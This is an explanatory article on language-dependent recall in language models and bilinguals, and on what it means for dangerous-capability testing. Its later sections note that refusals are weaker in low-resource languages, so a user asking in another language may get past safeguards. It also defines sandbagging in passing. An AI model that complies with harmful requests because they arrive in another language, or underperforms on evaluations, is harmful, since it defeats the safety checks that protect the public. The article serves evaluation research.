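# Language-dependent recall and hidden capabilities in AI model evaluations

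## What it means for a model to know something in only one language

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write from a very large body of text in many languages. It can converse in many languages, but the facts it can produce depend partly on the language of the question. *ECLeKTic*, a post on Google's research blog (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), illustrates this with the Sarwadharma inscription, an artifact from the time of King Kertanagara that was found in eastern Java. When a user asks about the inscription in Indonesian, a model such as Google's Gemini describes it in detail and gives its date, 1269. When asked in Chinese or German, the same model gives less information. Only the Indonesian Wikipedia has an article on the inscription.

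In April 2025, Goldman and Shaham called this a limitation of all leading models. They said that people, by contrast, can generally express what they know in every language they speak. The inscription only illustrates the limitation, and their evidence comes from ECLeKTic, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) built from articles that exist in just one of 12 Wikipedias.

The limitation also matters for safety. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these tests as especially concentrated in English. If a model can do something dangerous in another language that it fails to do in English, tests in English understate its abilities.

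### How a fact enters a model

A model learns most of its facts in pre-training, where it predicts the next piece of a text and each error leads to a small adjustment of its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Having the year 1269 in its parameters helps a model predict an article about the inscription slightly better, so repeated exposure tends to store the year there, which is called encoding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one current model's training data in general terms as publicly available information from the internet, information from third parties, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Further training teaches the model to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

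No step in this process guarantees that a model can recall a fact in every language. A famous event is described in dozens of languages, and a model can learn about it from each of them separately. If a fact appears in only one language, the model has to transfer it to the others. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the blog post, describes two ways this can happen. The model may represent the fact in a form that isn't specific to any language, or it may in effect translate the fact when it answers. If neither happens, the model can recall the fact only in the language it learned it in.

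The source language of a fact is the language in which it mainly appeared in the training text. Outsiders can rarely inspect that text, so Goldman and colleagues infer the source language from Wikipedia. If only one language edition has an article on a topic, they assume that text in other languages seldom mentions it. The query language, which Goldman and colleagues call the target language, is the language in which the user asks. The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy when the query language differs from the source language.

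The reasoning language is the language of the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and it can differ from both the source language and the query language. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) vary the reasoning language while holding the query language fixed. For instance, a Japanese prompt may instruct the model to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. In their illustrative example, the model invents an answer when it reasons in English but answers correctly when it reasons in Japanese. An evaluator who reports only that the questions were in English therefore omits a relevant condition, the reasoning language.

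### Never stored, not recalled, or withheld

If a model fails on a German question about the inscription, it may never have encoded the fact, it may have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it when asked in German, or it may be able to answer but withhold the answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares a fact that the model never stored to an empty shelf, and a stored fact that it cannot reach to a lost key. An accuracy score does not distinguish them, because both produce a wrong answer. The remedy for missing facts is a larger model or broader training text, while the remedy for unreachable facts is better use of what the model already stores.

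Their method for telling the two apart starts from a grade for each question,

g = c / (c + i),

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers among eight tries. A model encodes a fact if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one task that recreates the setting in which the fact originally stood, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact. It knows the fact if g exceeds 0.5 on all four of a set of ordinary questions, which vary the wording and the direction of asking. Direction matters because a model may correctly state where the band Oasis played its first gig and still fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. That is a recall failure: the model has stored the fact and does not produce it.

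One success is enough to show that a model has encoded a fact, provided that it did not work the answer out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues therefore allow no intermediate reasoning in the encoding tasks. A failure is weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because they accept that their tasks may not detect every fact the model holds.

The same logic applies to languages. If a model reliably answers 1269 when asked in Indonesian, it has stored the date, and a failure in German is a recall failure. If it fails in Indonesian too, it most likely never stored the date, although a better prompt could still show that it had. Hints provide some evidence that such recall failures occur. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language held the relevant knowledge, its score on their benchmark rose from 34.5% to 41.4%. A language's name doesn't contain the answer, so the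 model had probably stored some of the missing facts already, though the hint may also have helped it guess.

A model may also withhold an answer because its developers trained it to refuse certain requests, and a refusal lowers a test score just as ignorance does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how and troubleshooting in the creation of biological threats. The model scored 63.33%, against an expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal, and every cautious answer that stopped short of a full reply, as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. That difference of 16 questions moved the model from below the baseline to above it. On another test, with 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the same adjustment raised the score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, both below the expert threshold of 54%.

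OpenAI is right to treat the adjusted figures as upper bounds, because a model may refuse a question that it would have answered incorrectly.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to perform as well as it can. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the capabilities a motivated bad actor could probably reach with comparable effort, through further training, better prompts or more computation when the model answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) also lists scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work.

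Solving a problem shows that a model can solve it, but failing shows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since other prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options, and a model whose training text included the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

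Evaluators cannot easily tell how far a model's true capability exceeds its score because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, there is always some further way to improve the model's performance. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match their elicitation effort to what realistic adversaries could achieve, to leave a margin for better techniques, and to treat results as valid for a limited time, since methods that emerge months after a release may elicit abilities that nobody could reach at launch.

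*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited. The audit cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which differences in elicitation changed results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

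The language of a test is part of its configuration, like the prompt and the tools, and it is one of the easiest parts to change. Further training requires skill and access to the model's parameters, while asking in another language requires at most a translation program. An evaluator who tries to match the effort of a realistic adversary therefore has little reason to test in only one language.

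### What a low English score can support

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The developer decides in advance what level of ability would require stronger safeguards. An evaluator then questions the model in English and concludes from a low score that it lacks the ability. The developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards.

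Concluding from a low score that a model lacks knowledge is sound if the model never encoded that knowledge. It is unsound if the model refused to answer, or if it encoded the knowledge and would recall it when asked in another language. The Frontier Model Forum already counts it as good practice to check whether a low score reflects limited ability or refusal. Its 2026 brief adds that relevant technical knowledge is spread over non-English literature and communities, so an assessment conducted only in English "may understate what a model can surface". The brief does not estimate the size of the understatement, and there may not be one, because much of that knowledge could also exist in English.

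Score differences between languages have at least two sources. The proficiency effect comes from how well the model handles each language in general, and it usually favours English, the language in which models have typically seen the most text. The access effect comes from some knowledge being easier to reach in a particular language. English-only testing misses something when the access effect outweighs the proficiency effect, as it plausibly would for the inscription in Indonesian.

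Even then, the consequences depend on how far the model is from the level of concern. According to the Forum's 2025 report, if a model falls far short of that level, even a large measurement error would not mean it was close. An underestimate of a few points matters when a model is already near the level.

A higher score also doesn't translate directly into more danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they generally test single tools rather than an entire real project. Risk depends on uplift, which is how much further a user gets with the model than with the other resources available. A fact that a model recalls only in Indonesian provides little uplift to someone who could find it with an Indonesian web search.

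### Capability hidden by language

A hidden capability is something that a model can do under some conditions but did not show in the test it was given. Capability hidden by language is the best score over languages minus the English score, after allowing for the extra attempts:

H = B − E − a.

Here B is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one of the languages tried, E is its score with one attempt in English, and a is the gain expected from making the same number of attempts in English alone. The allowance for a is necessary because a model's answers vary between attempts. Testing in thirteen languages gives the model thirteen attempts at each question, and some of the added successes would also have come from asking thirteen times in English.

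Diskind and colleagues found that a model's single direct answers to English questions about general facts were right 66.5% of the time. When the model reasoned through each question once in each of 13 languages, at least one answer was right for 87.2% of the questions, an apparent gain of 20.7 points. But when it reasoned through each question 13 times in English, at least one answer was right for 84.0%. The allowance a is therefore 17.5 points, and H is only 3.2.

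That figure does not show how large H is elsewhere. The questions were about facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages, so a model could have learned them from English text. H could be larger for facts like the date of the inscription. B is also a generous measure because it counts a question as answered correctly if any attempt succeeds, while a user who does not know the answer has to pick it out from among the wrong ones.

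When language hides a capability, the model fails in English because the English question does not lead it to what it has stored. This differs from sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on an evaluation.

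## Language-dependent memory in bilingual people

Experiments with bilingual people show that the language of a question affects what a person remembers. The effect is clearest for personal memories and for questions with several right answers. It is weakest for single facts of the kind that language models often learn in one language but fail to recall in another.

### Memory and context

A person who cannot recall a stored word may recall it when given a cue. In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had people learn lists of words from named categories. According to the experiment's abstract, as reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, people recalled more words when given the category names as cues. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words people had missed without cues were available in memory but not accessible. Calderon and colleagues draw much the same distinction for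 models, between facts a model has not stored ("empty shelves") and facts it has stored but cannot access ("lost keys").

To help someone recall a word, a cue has to fit the way the person stored it. Someone who studies the word "cold" next to the weakly related word "ground" later gets a good deal of help from "ground" in recalling "cold". The word "hot" is much more strongly associated with "cold", but if it was absent during study, it may help no more than having no cue. Tulving and Donald Thomson stated the general rule in 1973 as the encoding specificity principle. *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, a 2025 encyclopedia article by Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, explains that people store information about the context along with the memory, so recall is easier when the context at recall resembles the context at encoding.

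The best-known test of this idea is Godden and Baddeley (1975), *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, carried out near Oban in Scotland. Sixteen divers listened to lists of 36 unrelated words, either on shore or about 20 feet under water. Four minutes later they wrote down as many words as they could, either in the same place or in the other one, and each diver went through all four combinations. Of the words they had heard on shore, they recalled an average of 13.5 on shore and 8.6 under water. Of the words they had heard under water, they recalled an average of 11.4 under water and 8.4 on shore. Neither place was reliably better overall. The disruption of moving probably doesn't explain the result, because in a second experiment divers who learned and recalled words on shore did as well when they took a short swim and dive in between as when they stayed put.

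Textbooks still describe this experiment, but its large effect may not be typical. Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated it with 16 divers in an Amsterdam swimming pool and found that they did not recall words better in the place where they had learned them. They even recalled words learned under water better on land than under water. The pool was heated and 180 cm deep, so the two contexts differed less than they had in Scotland. The divers also did all four conditions in about an hour and a half instead of over several days. Murre (2022) corrected the statistical analysis in an addendum but still did not count the result as a successful replication. Murre accepts that surroundings affect free recall, but puts the usual effect at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small.

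### Memories of one's own life

In *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, Marian and Neisser (2000) extended the principle from places to languages. If language is part of the context that people store, an interview in Russian should bring back more events from the Russian-speaking part of a person's life. They tested this in two experiments with Russian-English bilinguals. An earlier conference paper, *Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999), gives detailed figures for what appear to be the same experiments.

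In the first experiment, 20 students at Cornell University told stories from their lives in response to words such as "summer", "doctor" and "birthday". They had moved to the United States at an average age of 14. Each student received eight words in a Russian interview and eight others in an English one. To keep the students from guessing the purpose, the experimenter told them the study was about storytelling in different languages. Afterwards, the students said which language they had been speaking or hearing when each event happened.

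The students recalled an average of 5.15 events from Russian-speaking situations when interviewed in Russian, and 2.85 when interviewed in English. For events from English-speaking situations, the averages were 3.35 in the English interview and 1.3 in the Russian interview. Events at which people had spoken both languages came up about equally often in the two interviews.

This result did not show what had served as the cue. The Russian word for "doctor" might have brought back an event in which someone used that word, or the whole Russian conversation might have put the student in a Russian frame of mind. In the second experiment, with 24 students, the experimenter gave half of the prompt words in each interview in the other language. Each of the four combinations produced 96 memories. When the interview and the prompt were both in Russian, 10 of the 96 memories came from English-speaking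 situations. The number rose to 17 when only the prompt was in English, 27 when only the interview was, and 37 when both were. Each cue had an effect, and the effects added up. The language of the interview had the larger effect, though the difference was statistically significant only for the English memories.

Other researchers have since replicated the basic finding with Polish-Danish, Spanish-English, Japanese-English and Danish-English bilinguals, according to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues. Marian discusses an exception, a 1997 study by Robert Schrauf and David Rubin in which elderly Spanish-speaking immigrants recalled events from around age 40 whichever language the prompts were in. Marian's explanation is that these people had used both languages side by side for almost 40 years, so their age at the time of an event indicated little about which language they had stored it in.

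*Internal languages of retrieval* (Schrauf and Rubin, 2000), a later study, supports that explanation. Schrauf and Rubin asked older Hispanic immigrants which language, if any, each memory had come to mind in. The immigrants remembered events from their country of origin in Spanish and events from the United States in English, although each session took place in only one language. A person can therefore remember in a different language from that of the question, much as a model can reason in a different language from that of the query.

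These experiments recorded which memory came to mind first. A student who told a Russian story in the Russian interview might also have told an English one if the experimenter had asked about that event. The results show that language influences which memories come to mind first, but not that memories become unreachable in the other language.

### General knowledge

In 2007, Viorica Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya published a study whose questions were closer to the kind that evaluators ask models. The participants were 20 Mandarin-English bilinguals, all native speakers of Mandarin, who had started to learn English at about 11 and had lived in an English-speaking country for five and a half years on average. They rated their spoken Mandarin at 4.8 out of 5 and their spoken English at 3.35.

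The participants answered 48 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. A third of the questions, such as a request to name four lakes, had many right answers. Another third had two right answers, one probably learned in English and the other in Chinese. For example, when asked for a statue of someone with a raised arm looking into the distance, participants could name the Statue of Liberty or the statue of Mao. The remaining questions had a single right answer, probably learned in only one language. Many of the questions with answers probably learned in English were about local matters in the American Midwest, such as the name of the mayor of Chicago, because the participants might have learned better-known facts about the United States in Chinese.

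For the questions with several right answers, the language of the interview made a large difference to which answers came up:

| Type of answer | Asked in Mandarin | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Many right answers, learned in Mandarin | .76 | .45 |
| Many right answers, learned in English | .16 | .41 |
| Two right answers, learned in Mandarin | .72 | .49 |
| Two right answers, learned in English | .28 | .51 |

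Language had no significant effect on accuracy for the questions with one right answer, but it may have affected speed. For answers learned in Mandarin, participants took an average of 3.66 seconds to respond in Mandarin and 5.62 seconds in English, a difference that was significant in one of Marian and Kaushanskaya's two analyses. With 20 people and eight single-answer questions in each language, the study could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy.

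Marian and Kaushanskaya explain the contrast by how people select among possible answers. If a question has several right answers, people are more likely to give one associated with the language of the question. If it has only one, they give it in either language, perhaps more slowly.

The figures in the table fit this explanation. For the questions with two right answers, the two rates add up to 1.00 in each interview language. Participants almost always gave a right answer, and the language affected only which one. For the questions with many right answers, the totals were .92 in Mandarin and .86 in English. An examiner who accepted any right answer would have seen little difference between the languages, even though the answers differed a great deal.

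Culture might explain part of the result. Someone who hears a question in Mandarin may think about China and therefore name Chinese lakes. Marian and Kaushanskaya could not separate the influence of culture from that of language, because their participants had seldom learned about one culture in the language of the other. But they consider culture an insufficient explanation. Other researchers had found the effect with culturally neutral prompt words while the language of the interview stayed the same, and it also occurs with random word lists and academic material that have little to do with either culture.

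### When a weaker language hides the effect

A more direct way to rule out culture is to teach people new material and choose the language for them. Marian and Caitlin Fausey did this in 2006 with 24 Chilean bilinguals, who learned material about biology, chemistry, history and mythology in Spanish or English and then answered questions in one of the two languages. The 10 participants who were equally proficient in both languages gave more correct answers when the languages of learning and testing matched, but the other 14 showed no such effect on accuracy.

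Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that people with a weaker second language have to work harder to understand and remember anything in it, so the language is just one of many influences on what they recall. The groups were small, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but a 2023 study by Bilgin and colleagues is consistent with it. Turkish-English students who were highly proficient in both languages remembered stories better when they read and recalled them in the same language.

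Vander Beken and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which students are clearly weaker in one language. They found in 2020 that when proficiency in the second language is low, the disadvantage of taking a test in that language outweighs the benefit of having learned the material in it. A student with weak English who read a text in English may therefore do better on a test in their native language, even though the languages don't match.

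Simple algebra shows how this can hide an access effect. Suppose that asking in a person's stronger language raises accuracy by p, the proficiency effect, and that asking in the language of learning raises it by m, the access effect. The advantage of asking in the stronger language is then

- p + m for material the person learned in the stronger language;
- p − m for material the person learned in the weaker language.

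If p is larger than m, the person scores higher in the stronger language on everything, so checking only which language gives the better score will not reveal the access effect. Half the difference between the two advantages still equals m. For the questions with many right answers in the Mandarin study, the advantages of asking in Mandarin were .31 and −.25, so m was .28 and p was only .03. The proficiency effect was so small partly because participants who could not think of an answer from one language could fall back on the other.

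In other studies, proficiency clearly matters. *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information*, a 2026 study of mostly English-dominant bilinguals, found that participants recalled details correctly with an estimated probability of .57 when they had heard a story in English and .42 when they had heard it in Spanish. Recall in each language rose with vocabulary scores in that language. *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition* (2025) reports that people tend to recall words from their first language better but recognise words from their second language better. Tests that ask people to produce an answer may therefore give different results from tests that ask them to pick it out, even for the same memory.

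Studies of mathematics have found both effects. Bilingual students are generally better at solving problems in their native language. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues report from three studies that these students are also slower and less accurate when the language of the test differs from the language of instruction. In one of the three, by Kempert and colleagues, students who were highly proficient in both languages benefited most when the two matched. This extends the findings from memory for facts to a skill, though solving a problem at school also depends on remembered facts and procedures. One of the encyclopedia article's four authors can recite the multiplication table in Spanish but not in English.

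### Other explanations

The encoding specificity principle is the most established explanation of these results, but Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list four others. Some of these concern what a person stores, so they would produce differences between languages even if recall worked perfectly.

One is grammar. English speakers usually put the manner of a movement into the verb, as in "Claudia leaped onto the court", while Spanish speakers tend to put the direction into the verb and add the manner separately, if at all. In a 2022 study by Filipović, Spanish speakers remembered the manner of movements less well than English speakers who knew no Spanish. If people pay less attention to a detail because their language makes it harder to express, they may never store it, in which case switching languages later cannot help them recall it.

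Another explanation involves words that sound similar across languages. An English-Spanish bilingual who hears "clock" while looking for a clock also tends to look at a nail, because the Spanish word for nail, "clavo", starts with the same sounds. They may then remember the nail better. Here too, language influences memory by directing attention during encoding.

Dual coding theory holds that people store both sensory and verbal information, and that bilinguals have a verbal route to a memory in each language. A second route would make it easier to recall a fact when the first one fails, which helps to explain why people so often succeed in the other language. The last explanation is that a memory is a network of connections between nerve cells, which strengthen with use. The language a person is using when the memory forms becomes part of this network, and hearing it again helps to activate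 the rest. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think all these mechanisms probably work together.

### Self-descriptions and moral choices

Language also affects how bilinguals describe themselves. In 2002 Michael Ross and colleagues asked Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in either Chinese or English. Those who wrote in Chinese mentioned the groups they belonged to more often, rated their self-esteem lower and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. Selective recall could contribute, because people using Chinese may remember more of their life in China and describe themselves accordingly. Using Chinese may also remind them of what people expect of a Chinese speaker.

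Moral choices also shift with language. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five in a hypothetical dilemma when they read it in a foreign language. A common explanation is emotional distance. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also describe this distance in psychotherapy, where patients often find it easier to talk about a trauma in their second language because their native language carries stronger emotions. This explanation doesn't involve recall, so when a model expresses different values in different languages, the cause need not be knowledge that is hard to reach.

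### How far the analogy with models goes

People and models both sometimes fail to recall things they have stored, and the right cue can help. Gemini scored higher when told which language held the relevant knowledge, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's participants recalled more words when given category names. Weak proficiency in a language can also hide the fact that a person or model retrieves some knowledge more easily in that language.

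The analogy is weakest for facts with a single right answer, such as the date of the Sarwadharma inscription or the name of the mayor of Chicago. Marian and Kaushanskaya's participants answered questions of this kind about as accurately in either language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* that bilinguals can usually recall a fact in their other proficient language, and contrast this flexibility with the inconsistency of language models.

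Liu and colleagues traced how OLMo-7B, a small open model from 2024 trained mostly on English text, acquired 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Its accuracy in English reached about 80% early in training, while its accuracy in most other languages stayed much lower until the end. When the model recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too, so the gap ran mainly in one direction. The Mandarin speakers, by contrast, showed an effect in both directions. The difference may be partly because Liu and colleagues asked about facts such as the capital of France, which English text covers well. Their results are little guide to how a model recalls facts that appear only in Indonesian.

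Bilingual people sometimes have trouble recalling in one language what they learned in another. The balanced bilinguals in Marian and Fausey's study did worse on academic material when the language changed between learning and testing, and one of the encyclopedia article's authors can easily recall a childhood phone number in Romanian but struggles to do so in English. Goldman and Shaham's remark that people can express what they know in every language they speak is therefore generally true, with exceptions that may be most common for things learned by rote.

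A model also has no personal experiences to remember. Hearing Russian could remind the Cornell students of a place, a family and a period of their lives, as well as words. The autobiographical experiments, which other researchers have replicated most often, therefore have no direct counterpart in models. Something like encoding specificity is still possible, because the language of a training text is part of the context from which a model learns to predict the next word. The experiments on general knowledge are a better guide, and they suggest comparing the content of a model's answers as well as their accuracy. If models resemble people in this respect, a request to list methods or materials could produce different items in Mandarin and English even when the two lists score equally well.

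## Three views of what language gaps mean for testing

Researchers broadly agree that a model's accuracy and refusals vary with the language of the question, but they draw different conclusions about testing. On the access view, a model can recall some knowledge mainly in the language it learned it in, so English-only tests understate what it can do. On the proficiency view, English tests already reveal nearly everything a model can do, and lower scores in other languages reflect a weaker command of those languages. On the safeguards view, differences in refusals matter most, and they are a problem for safety training rather than capability tests. These names are shorthand, and some papers support more than one view.

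### The access view

Some subjects appear almost entirely in Japanese, Hindi or Indonesian text, and a model that has stored a fact from such text may still fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models store nearly every fact in their test but often cannot produce it when asked directly. They conclude that recall gets worse the more a question differs from the patterns in which the model learned the fact. Their evidence concerns rare facts and reversed questions, but asking in English about something the model read only in Japanese is the same kind of difference.

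Diskind and colleagues describe switching between languages as a strategy for "unlocking latent parametric knowledge", meaning stored facts that ordinary questions do not bring out. They also reject the common assumption that a model does best when it works through every question in English, writing that a single language "cannot act as a universal key".

Many studies have nevertheless found that models do best in English. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), which calls models "locally monolingual", attributes this to the choice of questions. English sources cover general knowledge most thoroughly, so a test of general knowledge favours English and is a poor measure of local knowledge. The paper also suggests that retrieving a fact depends little on general ability in a language. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages by Dieuwke Hupkes and Nikolay Bogoychev,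 supports the same view, reporting that access to information in the relevant language "wins out over the generally stronger English performance".

The Frontier Model Forum applies this reasoning to dangerous capabilities in a one-sentence warning about English-only assessments. The warning covers only cases where the model draws on knowledge mainly available in other languages. If the warning is right, a low English score is not enough to clear a model in those cases. The evaluator also needs some reason to think the model would do no better in the language of the relevant literature, since a malicious user can try several languages and needs only one that works.

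### The proficiency view

Models are typically trained on more English than any other language, so on the proficiency view, an English score is close to the best a model can do in any language. Results for the newest models seem to support this. *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives scores for Claude Fable 5.2 on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of a widely used knowledge test. The model's scores in 14 other languages are between 98.5% and 99.8% of its English score, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have seen its best result.

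Where scores do fall, the model may just be answering less consistently. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, distinguish two kinds of error. Suppose a model has learned from Indonesian text that the Sarwadharma inscription dates from 1269. If the model can't access that fact when asked in German, its answers should be guesses unrelated to 1269. If it is only less certain in German, its answers should scatter around 1269, and the most common answer over many attempts should be right. Piratla and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten questions in the ECLeKTic benchmark fit the second pattern. On those questions, asking several times may help as much as changing the language.

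Gaps in reasoning have a similar explanation. A model may misread a question in Swahili and then reason well about the wrong problem. According to *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), earlier work by Kang and colleagues identified such failures of understanding as a major source of these gaps. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) supports this explanation, since models specially trained to reason in another language still did better when the question was in English.

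If weak proficiency is the main problem, there are several ordinary remedies. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that models store but cannot produce directly. Translation lets the model work on an English version of the question, and search lets it look up what it cannot remember. Piratla and colleagues and Diskind and colleagues tested models without search, so the gaps they found are gaps in memory and could be smaller for a model that can use the web. There may be little gap in skills to explain, because *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found only limited variation in accuracy across 43 languages on questions from school tests.

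These remedies work less well for languages with little text online. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that leading models translate well between widely used languages, but quality drops sharply in low-resource ones. This is a serious problem for people who speak those languages, but it does little to weaken the argument about testing. If a model does badly in a low-resource language because it understands it poorly, its English score is still the better guide to what it can do.

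On this view, an evaluator should put any extra effort into more attempts, longer reasoning and better tools in English. Translating a dangerous-capability test is expensive because the graders need to know both the language and the science. The model would also probably score lower on the translated test.

### The safeguards view

A model gives someone serious help with a weapon only if it is able to help and does not refuse. On the safeguards view, refusal varies far more between languages than ability does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of widely used ones. A model may therefore still be able to use most of its knowledge in a language where it has had little training in when to refuse.

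*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Claude Fable 5.2 loses at most 1.5% of its English score on Global-MMLU. These results come from different models and are not strictly comparable, but they show why some researchers regard refusals as the more urgent problem. The same paper found that models still represent a request as harmful internally when they fail to refuse it, so poor understanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

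Developers can also change refusals without changing ability. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found that training a model to refuse in English was not enough to make it safe in other languages. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering the model's Global-MMLU score. This suggests that the remedy is better safety training, which developers can do whether or not they test capabilities in English.

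Refusals can also distort a comparison of capabilities. Suppose a model scores higher on a test about biological weapons in Swahili than in English. Someone who holds the access view might conclude that Swahili brings out hidden knowledge, when the model had only refused some questions in English that it answered in Swahili. The distortion was large in OpenAI's biology test of GPT-6 Astra. It can also make a model look less capable in another language than in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that safety training reduced a model's usefulness more in most of the other languages tested than in English, and that many of these languages also got weaker protection.

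However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were least safe in English. The Frontier Model Forum adds that when safety gets worse outside English, it is unclear whether the cause is the model itself or the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers in the finished product. Both points complicate the usual picture of strong safeguards in English and weak ones elsewhere, but they do not undermine the claim that refusals need testing in many languages.

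### Where the views are compatible

The access and proficiency effects can both be real and work in opposite directions. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *The Masked Advantage* that models did better in English on questions unrelated to any particular culture. After they adjusted for that general advantage, the local language gave better access to local knowledge in nearly every case.

Suppose weak proficiency lowers a model's scores in Greek by 8 points, but better access raises them by 5 points on questions about Greek customs. On those questions, the model scores 3 points higher in English, as the proficiency view predicts, even though the access effect is real. If weak proficiency lowers a later version's scores by only 2 points, that version scores 3 points higher in Greek. Better command of other languages could therefore make English-only tests less adequate for such questions,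 even as the average gap between languages shrinks.

The noisy-answer and poor-access explanations may also overlap. Piratla and colleagues show that answers vary more outside the source language but say the cause remains unclear. Answers may vary more because the question is only weakly connected to the stored fact. In that case, both explanations would imply that the model has the fact and that a single attempt in English may miss it. They would still differ on whether to ask again in English or switch languages.

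The measure H, capability hidden by language, can help settle that disagreement because it already allows for the extra attempts. H should be close to zero if noise is the whole explanation, but it should stay positive for any facts that really are easier to recall in their source language.

The safeguards view is compatible with both of the others because refusal and ability are separate factors:

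P(correct help) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct if it complies).

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in English and answers 80% of those correctly, so it gives correct help 8% of the time. If it complies with 50% in Swahili and answers 60% of those correctly, it gives correct help 30% of the time. This invented example shows how a model can be less capable in a language but more dangerous in it. A developer needs to know both how often the model complies and how often its answers are correct. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in every language may still have a dangerous ability, and a user might get around the refusals.

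### Four questions on which they part

The case for testing dangerous capabilities in more languages depends on the answers to four questions.

One question is whether the model has stored the missing knowledge, since no choice of language can bring out a fact it never learned. The access view and the explanation from noisy answers both require at least some of the missing facts to be in the model. The answer probably differs from fact to fact. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly all of the facts they tested. By contrast, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) identified regional questions on which a group of models did no better than chance in either English or the original language, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge.

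The second question is whether models do better in any other language than in English, which requires an access effect larger than the proficiency effect. Romanou and colleagues found that four leading commercial models did better on regional facts in the original language, while most models with publicly available parameters did better in English. Poor translations could explain part of the commercial models' result, since a badly translated English question is harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Similar average scores in two languages can also hide differences in which questions were answered correctly, as with the Mandarin-English bilinguals.

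The third question is whether skills vary by language as facts do. A date may appear in only one language, but a method of solving equations appears in many and gives the same result in all of them. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* that models did better at mathematics in languages with more text online, which favours English, and that larger models and reasoning narrowed the gap. If other skills follow this pattern, the access view applies mainly to tasks that depend on obscure facts, but it applies more widely if some skills rely on procedures that a model learned mostly in one language. This matters because someone attempting a biological or cyber attack has to plan, troubleshoot and adapt as well as recall facts.

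It is unclear whether the effect extends to dangerous tasks. Most of the evidence for the access view concerns local knowledge, such as regional history and customs, which people write about mainly in their own language. Dangerous technical knowledge may be less tied to one language. The effect would matter only if a model recalled something in another language that it does not produce in English and that gives an attacker uplift. If such cases are rare, the safeguards view is right about where most of the danger lies, and testing refusals in many languages should come first.

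## Whether the missing knowledge is stored or was never learned

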